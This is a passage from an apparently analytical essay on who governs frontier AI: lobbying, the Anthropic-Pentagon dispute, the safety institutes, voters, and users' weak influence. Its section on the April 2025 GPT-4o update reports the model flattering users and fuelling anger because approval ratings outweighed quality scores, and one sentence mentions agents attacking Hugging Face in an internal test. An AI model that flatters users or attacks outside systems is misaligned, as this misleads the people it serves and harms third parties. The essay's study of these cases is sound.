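The companies' efforts to defeat SB 1047 are well documented, and SB 53, the law that followed, was easier on them. It is harder to show that the stricter bill would have served the public better, or that lobbying caused the veto. The bill's opponents included academics and Democratic members of Congress, and Newsom objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because SB 53 still gives the public information it did not have before.

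### Overriding the states

Companies have also sought federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed protecting companies from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* quotes the company's complaint about "781 and counting" AI bills in the states.

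A company that operates nationally has good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and its customers might too. But OpenAI was offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from binding law. The Senate rejected the general idea in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. This was lobbying rather than capture, because the companies and their allies had tried to shift policy and had, at that point, failed.

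OpenAI then changed its approach. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes a campaign, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", to persuade Democratic states to pass similar laws that could become the model for a national one. By June, OpenAI supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill (OpenAI, 2026). It also wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. It wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks once such a framework was in place.

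Mandatory evaluation is a much better offer to the public than voluntary review, but the timing is risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that Congress can override state laws quickly, while the evaluation methods, the measures of dangerous capabilities and the certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to develop. If they took three years and pre-emption began at once, the public would lose the state rules for three years and have little in their place. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were working. OpenAI says it supports pre-emption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", which is compatible with that approach but leaves unclear whether pre-emption could begin as soon as the framework passed.

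### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

The opposite charge is that large developers welcome safety rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench existing companies. The benefits go to a few firms while the costs are spread widely, as in Stigler's theory of regulation, and legislators know too little about the technology to resist those firms. Dickinson would rely mainly on the laws of fraud, contract and injury, which apply to everyone.

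The size of the effect depends on how a rule is written. Suppose every developer had to pay $10 million for safety tests. That would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion training a model, but a start-up that spends $1 million adapting an existing model would pay 11 times as much in total. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

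*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also disputes the history behind the charge, arguing that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out and have more often used existing ones. But regulation could still give large companies a subtler advantage. One congressional staffer or former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement may have reflected self-interest or a sincere belief in its own practices, which are hard to tell apart when both favor the same law.

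Neither charge fits an industry whose companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws, while OpenAI was asking for relief from them. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his own AI company. Stigler expected organised opposition to make it harder for an industry to get its way, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists many more potential opponents, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. A translator who fears losing work may find an ally among these groups. But they would lobby for their own members, and might resist a safe model that lowered the price of legal advice as firmly as a dangerous one.

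The disagreement between developers now extends to election funding. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy", and one of Wei and colleagues' experts said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These were early commitments, not final totals. Candidates who want stricter rules now depend partly on money from Anthropic, which could stop giving it if the rules became too expensive.

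## Governments with their own stake in AI: the United States

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Anthropic hardly controls the administration. But the administration buys AI, promotes it, owns part of a chipmaker and uses the technology to compete with China, and its party has to win elections. Even without lobbying, any of these can pull a government away from the interests of the people AI affects.

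### The two uses in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

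In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might make it provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

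Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced the federal ban, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the company "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Dario Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

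### Two claims to speak for Americans

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument because voters chose Trump and can replace his party, Congress controls the military's budget, and nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its software will support, national defence depends partly on the views of that supplier's owners, and the next supplier's owners may have much worse views. Amodei conceded part of the point when he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

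Anthropic made two arguments in reply. The first was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fire weapons by itself, which the company that trained it was well placed to know. The second was that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people but have too few analysts to study them, while a model could read them all. Under "all lawful uses", people would depend on limits that Congress had set before such analysis was practical.

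In the second argument, Anthropic acted as a trustee, judging what would be good for Americans without having asked them. The technical argument is easier to defend because it rests on knowledge the government lacked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

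Neither side claimed to speak for everyone. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners abroad, who already have much weaker protection against American spying under American law. The limit on autonomous weapons would have done more for foreigners, who are more likely than Americans to be harmed by American weapons.

One company's refusal may also achieve little, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can usually find a supplier with fewer objections. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Biddle (2026) obtained documents showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

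### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The table draws on Lin's order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal judges at length.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
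| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found the government's case weak. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. When it became clear that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. But the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, and the government did not explain why those tests would miss the sabotage. Lin held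 that the Department could choose any supplier but could not punish a company for criticizing it. She also blocked the wider federal ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the newer law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and the Department has to keep buying new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Axios'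 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

Katsas's worry is reasonable, since an army that relies on a model needs to know what the next version will refuse to do. That worry would have justified changing supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but it is a poor explanation for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business. Anthropic told Lin that the measures, if reinstated, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer that expects such a penalty has a reason to keep quiet about its safety objections, and the public then hears less about risks that developers know best.

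The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither case will settle whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance. Congress could settle that with a law, which would bind every supplier and every future secretary of war.

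### Shareholder, exporter and rival

In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid mostly with grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained little direct control. But it loses about $89 million for every 1% that Intel's shares fall below the purchase price.

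The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25% of the sales. The government had restricted these exports to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, but it now earns money when its officials decide that a sale is safe enough to approve.

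These sums are tiny beside federal spending of about $7 trillion a year, and it would be surprising if they decided policy alone.

The government's strategic interest is larger. In proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI quoted Trump's executive order that American policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. Any safety rule that delays an American model works against that aim unless an equivalent rule delays Chinese models. Anthropic makes the same argument about its competitors when it declines to pause alone.

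### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, to test advanced models and develop the science of testing them. Neither institute had the legal power to make a developer provide a model. Both governments changed their institute's name and priorities in 2025.

In February of that year Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It still tests leading models, studies how people might lose control of them, and funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The narrower remit includes the dangers that could harm the most people, including people not yet born, but it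 does less for job applicants rejected by a biased model.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. It also has to assess foreign rivals' systems, and its September 2025 evaluation found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If Portugal and its European partners write rules to protect the translator in Lisbon, the American body that knows most about the models may have to argue against those rules.

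OpenAI wants Congress to assign compulsory evaluations to the centre. This would give the centre more power over developers, but its job of examining American products would still conflict with its job of promoting them.

### What voters reward

Elections should correct a government that neglects the public, provided that voters notice and care. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

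Suppose a president can spend $10 million on flood defences now or on relief after the flood. If each dollar spent on defences prevents $15 of damage, as estimated, they would prevent about $150 million of damage, but the residents they protect may never learn that they were in danger. People who receive relief know what they lost and who sent the money. The $15 figure is rough, since a few enormous disasters can move any estimate of damage, and counties that obtain preparedness money may also be better run. Even if the figure were $5, the president would still have a political incentive to choose relief, although defences would be the better use of the money. Testing AI models has the same political weakness as flood defences, because voters don't see the attacks it prevents.

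Voters who ignore prevention may care about the future but doubt that the government will deliver. Their votes look the same whether the reason is doubt or impatience. Suppose a voter must pay $1 now for a benefit worth $15 in 20 years. If the benefit is certain, the voter will refuse only if they discount the future at more than 14.5% a year, which is very impatient. But a voter who discounts at a modest 3% would also refuse if they thought the chance of receiving the benefit was below about 12%.

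Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), a survey experiment about reforming Social Security, the American public pension. They varied how long people would have to wait for a reform's benefits. Support fell as the wait grew, largely because respondents became less certain that the benefits would arrive. A preference for earlier benefits in itself explained much less of the fall.

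This is the more hopeful explanation, because a government can do something about doubt. It can put money in a protected fund or give a task to a body that the next administration cannot easily redirect, as many countries have done by letting independent central banks set interest rates. The American safety institute lasted about 19 months before a new administration changed its purpose, so a voter would have had good reason to distrust promises of long-term AI safety work. Still, pensions mostly concern people who are alive, and someone could trust the government completely but not want to pay for people who will be born in 2090.

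### Powers that only governments have

Both companies in these disputes want the government to have more authority over them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before release. Anthropic believes the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Unlike a single developer, a government can make every competitor hold back, at least within its territory.

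The government can also tax developers. In the earlier example of a risky model that would earn its developer $1 billion, a tax of slightly more than that would make the release unprofitable. The government could collect the tax in advance, whereas a bankrupt company could not pay for a catastrophe afterward.

A binding safety rule often helps people who had no vote on it. Developers sell much the same models around the world, so a rule that stops a model from helping to attack a power grid in Ohio also makes people in Lisbon safer. Such a rule may spare later generations a disaster too. But the US government chooses whom to protect, and in June 2026 it treated foreigners as the threat. Citing security concerns, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "by any foreign national" (quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Anthropic replied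 that officials had found only a narrow way around its safeguards, and it shut off both models for every customer while it sought to have the order lifted.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reported that only American organisations with federal approval could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model for finding and fixing security flaws. If the newer one was better at this, an approved American hospital could defend its network with a better tool than a hospital in Lisbon could use. The restriction may also have kept the model from foreign attackers, so its overall effect on people abroad is unclear.

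Tax revenue mostly stays with the country that collects it. If AI puts a translator in Portugal out of work, neither an American tax on developers nor the US government's share of chip sales will pay for retraining. Future Americans could benefit if the money went into research or repaid debt, but they have no say in how it is spent.

Compulsory disclosure helps people in other countries more easily, because a published safety report is as useful in Lisbon as in Washington. But the government has to publish what it learns. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in June to give the government a preview of its latest models. By August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were attacking its approach as "ad-hoc".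 Some secrecy about hacking methods is sensible, but outsiders cannot judge a safeguard they know nothing about, and they learned more from California's public complaint against OpenAI.

Americans can vote out a government that uses these powers badly. Foreigners have no vote in American elections, but their own governments can restrict an American model at home or bargain over the terms of its sale. The translator has some influence over those decisions through Portuguese and European elections. A small country that depends on American models has less bargaining power than the European Union. People who are not yet born cannot vote in any country's elections.

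## Users as customers and as voters

A dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription without waiting for an election, as a voter must. Developers can therefore argue that competition for users already makes them serve the people AI affects. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), "We build these models for our users." Users also see far more of a model's everyday behaviour than any trustee or regulator.

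The argument holds only if users know what is good for them, can leave a developer that serves them badly, and have interests that match everyone else's. "Everyone else" includes the half of American adults who do not use chatbots and people not yet born.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI accidentally tested the first premise in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

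OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval counts for more than a third.

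Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the checks OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

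OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, it had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Users, whose approval had helped cause the mistake, also helped end it within days by reacting to the new version, far sooner than a court or regulator could have acted. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

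Some users were very attached to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. They protested again when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The protests do not prove that the model was bad for these users, since people also liked its writing style and warmth. But a developer that listens to its most committed users may hear mainly from those who depend on the product most.

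### How people rate advice that misleads them

The main evidence that people reward flattery at their own expense comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When the forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

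Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

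| | Imagined disputes, first experiment | Imagined disputes, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, after flattery compared with criticism | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nonetheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the second experiment, half of the participants thought a person had written the reply. This half trusted the reply more than the others did, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

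These results count against the first premise, but they come from comparing a flattering model with a critical one. A model that takes no side might differ from the critical one nearly as much as the flattering one did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral model, by having a second model strip the approving language out of each answer. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the flattering or the neutral version. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the flattering version were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues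 found came from the criticism, although it is not quite a failed replication, because the experiment measured blame instead of willingness to apologise.

The same team found a slower effect in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal problems. By the end, users of the flattering model were nearly as inclined to take such problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model. The difference is small, and users of the flattering model did not spend less time with other people.

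In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have known what they were choosing. A person who wants comfort after a bad day is not making a mistake by choosing it, but it becomes a problem if they act on it as though it were advice.

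### The case that users can look after themselves

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

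The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user's leaning, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart. Extra flattery weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

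Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users, which fits that explanation.

Both sets of results can be right. A chatbot can give an investor facts about risk that the investor had not considered, and those facts are useful even if it presents them selectively. When somebody describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only that person's account and can add little except an opinion on who was right, so a flattering answer gives the user less information.

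Knowing that a chatbot flatters them may not protect users from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them slightly less trusting of the chatbot and slightly less keen to use it again. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends, although the study could not rule out a small effect on their certainty.

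Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that the market rewards ever more flattery. Their participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that people usually saw heavily flattering answers as less warm than moderately supportive ones, except in personal relationship conflicts, where the most flattering answers seemed warmer again.

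But customers who punish a developer for making its model more flattering may also punish it for making the model less flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and first measured how well each version stood up to a user who kept insisting on a wrong answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
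|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter heavily | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The fourth version was instructed to flatter gently. Two experiments tested all four versions. In one, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions, and in the other, 198 people asked for comments on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either flattering version above the one with no special instructions, and the quality of their finished emails did not differ much between versions.

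A developer watching those ratings would have no reason to make its model more flattering, but it would have a reason not to make it more accurate. Customers stopped the April 2025 update, but they would not have pushed the developer to reduce the ordinary level of flattery. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people most often said they wanted truthfulness from AI. People wanted it in general but rated truthful answers lower when those answers contradicted them.

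### What leaving can achieve

The second premise is partly true. People can switch between chatbots more easily than between banks, and many use several. However, users who wanted to keep GPT-4o couldn't get it from another company, because only OpenAI could run it. People will also find it harder to give up a chatbot that remembers years of their conversations.

Subscribers who cancel cost a developer very little revenue unless many do it together. The risky model in the earlier example would earn its developer $1 billion. At $20 a month, a subscriber pays $240 a year, so about 4.2 million subscribers would have to leave for a year to offset that gain. Each would lose a useful product, and none could be confident that the others would cancel too.

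Customers also react only to what they notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test, so a ChatGPT subscriber would have seen no change in the product that month. Unlike most AI risks, flattery is visible to users on their own screens.

### People who never rated the answer

Every quarrel in the experiments had a friend, colleague or relative on the other side. When participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues wrote to that person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the chatbot, but only 50% did so after a flattering one. Users rated the flattering chatbot highly, but the people who missed out on an apology could not rate it.

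The third premise is therefore doubtful even in a dispute between two people, and it gets weaker as the harm spreads across more people. Suppose the risky model is worth $10 to each of its 100 million users, and its $10 billion of expected harm falls equally on 8 billion people. Each person then bears $1.25 of the harm, so a user still comes out $8.75 ahead and has a selfish reason to want the release. The model is worth $1 billion to its users in total and earns the developer another $1 billion, but its expected harm is $10 billion.

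Letting users vote on the release would not help if they voted in their own interest, because each would still gain $8.75. If everyone alive voted, the 7.9 billion non-users could stop it, which would protect someone like a translator in Lisbon who has never used a chatbot. But if most of the harm fell on people born in 2090, living non-users would have no selfish reason to vote against the release either.

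### Facebook's three elections

Facebook is the best-known company to have let its users vote on its rules. In February 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left. Users protested, and Facebook reversed the change and promised them a say. Facebook (2009) announced that a vote would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. The company still made decisions about its products itself.

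Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos explain in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that after the first vote, a proposal went to a ballot only if it attracted 7,000 comments. Two proposals met that threshold.

| Date | Proposal | Votes | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New principles and terms, including the voting system | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% in favour | Adopted it |
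| June 2012 | Changes to the terms and data policy | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | Further changes, including an end to voting | 668,872 | About 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted it |

Turnout never came near the 30% threshold. In 2009 Facebook ignored the threshold and treated the vote as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In 2012 it applied the threshold twice and called the results advisory. All three times, the outcome was the one the company had proposed.

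Facebook's last vote would have been binding only if about 318 million people had taken part, roughly 475 times as many as did. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, the company's announcement of the result, Schrage (2012) says Facebook made "substantial efforts" to inform users by email and in their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the period and found many complaints that users had learned of the vote too late. Some found the notice in a spam folder after voting had closed.

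Facebook had a reasonable argument for disregarding the result, since the 589,141 people who voted against its proposal in December were self-selected and made up less than one in a thousand users. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, also complained that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded quantity over quality. But low turnout was predictable, for the same reason that Stigler's consumers ignored import quotas. A company takes very little risk in asking for its users' opinion if it sets a threshold that any vote is unlikely to reach.

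### Asking a sample instead

A random sample of 1,000 users, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would have told Facebook more about what its users wanted than 668,872 volunteers did. OpenAI tried something closer to random sampling in an exercise it called collective alignment, and published the results in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

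The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI revised some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, so the participants had even less formal power than Facebook's voters, whose votes could in theory have bound the company.

Participants in the exercise answered a better question than users do when they click a thumbs-up button. A user who rates an answer to their own problem reports whether they liked it, whereas participants who rank answers to someone else's question have to think about how a model should treat people in general, and their pride isn't at stake when the best answer is unwelcome. That might produce a model that flatters less, though nobody has shown that it did here.

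### A vote that binds everyone

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, used a game about sharing a resource with later players to test how much difference it makes when a group decides by a common rule instead of one person at a time. Five players recruited online share a pool of 100 units (Harvard Gazette, 2014). Each can take up to 20 units, which are worth money. If the five take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. The later players can neither reward nor punish the earlier ones.

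Hauser and colleagues compared three ways of deciding:

- **Individual choice.** Each player took what they liked. Groups almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than their share.
- **A vote that bound everyone.** Each player proposed an amount, and all five received the median, the middle proposal. Groups consistently preserved the pool.
- **A vote that bound only some.** Three players had to accept the median of their votes, while the other two took what they liked. The vote no longer protected the pool.

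Suppose four players want to take 10 units each and the fifth wants 20. If they act alone, they take 60 and the pool is gone. If they vote, the median is 10, so they take 50 and the pool refills. The vote stops the greedy player from ruining the result for the others, even though nobody has become more generous. Under the third rule, the vote binds only three players. If the two free players take 20 each, the other three can take only 10 units between them, or about 3 each, if the pool is to survive.

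Voting also helped by reassuring people who were willing to hold back only if others did. Such a player might take 20 units when deciding alone, because holding back seemed pointless, but vote for 10.

People who choose an AI product are like Hauser's individual players. A user who gives up a powerful but risky model loses its benefits without stopping its release. Someone could sensibly buy the model and still support a law that kept it from everyone, so buying it does not show approval of its release. A vote among one developer's users would resemble the third rule, because competitors could still release such models.

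Two other experiments support this. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that groups seldom gave enough to later groups voluntarily, and that letting members punish each other only partly solved the problem. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players had a 50% chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next round, which generally made them more careful with it. Living users have that kind of stake in the next 20 years of AI, but hardly any in the years after 2090.

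The voting game was much easier than regulating AI. Players knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas no one can tell voters how much risk from AI is sustainable. Saving the pool also cost each player at most 10 units. Even a binding vote protects later people only if most voters care about them, since a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool. Outside the laboratory, American voters have rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness, though they were judging politicians on many subjects at once, not setting one rule directly.

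### A seat for later people

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues changed who took part in the discussion rather than the voting rule. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), they had groups of three Japanese students choose between two options. One paid the group more but left less for later groups, and the other paid less but left later groups no worse off. In some groups, one member had to speak on behalf of future people. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* also describes this design.

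Among groups with a deputy, 60% chose the option that protected later groups, compared with 28% of groups without one. The deputy was a student with no expertise and no power to overrule the other two, so the change came from giving one person the job of raising the subject.

A company board or a parliamentary committee could appoint a similar deputy at almost no cost, and Israel, Hungary and Wales have each given an official a broadly similar job. But 40% of the groups with a deputy still took the larger payment. The experimenters also chose the deputies and had no stake in what they argued, whereas a developer appointing one to its own board would have an interest in picking someone who agreed with it. The students also knew that later groups would want more money.

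## Independent evaluators and who pays them

In a Morning Consult poll, Americans trusted independent scientists most to make decisions about AI. But a scientist who tests a company's model needs an income and the company's permission to examine the model's internals, and either need can affect the result. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from research on factory pollution in India.

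### Pollution audits in Gujarat

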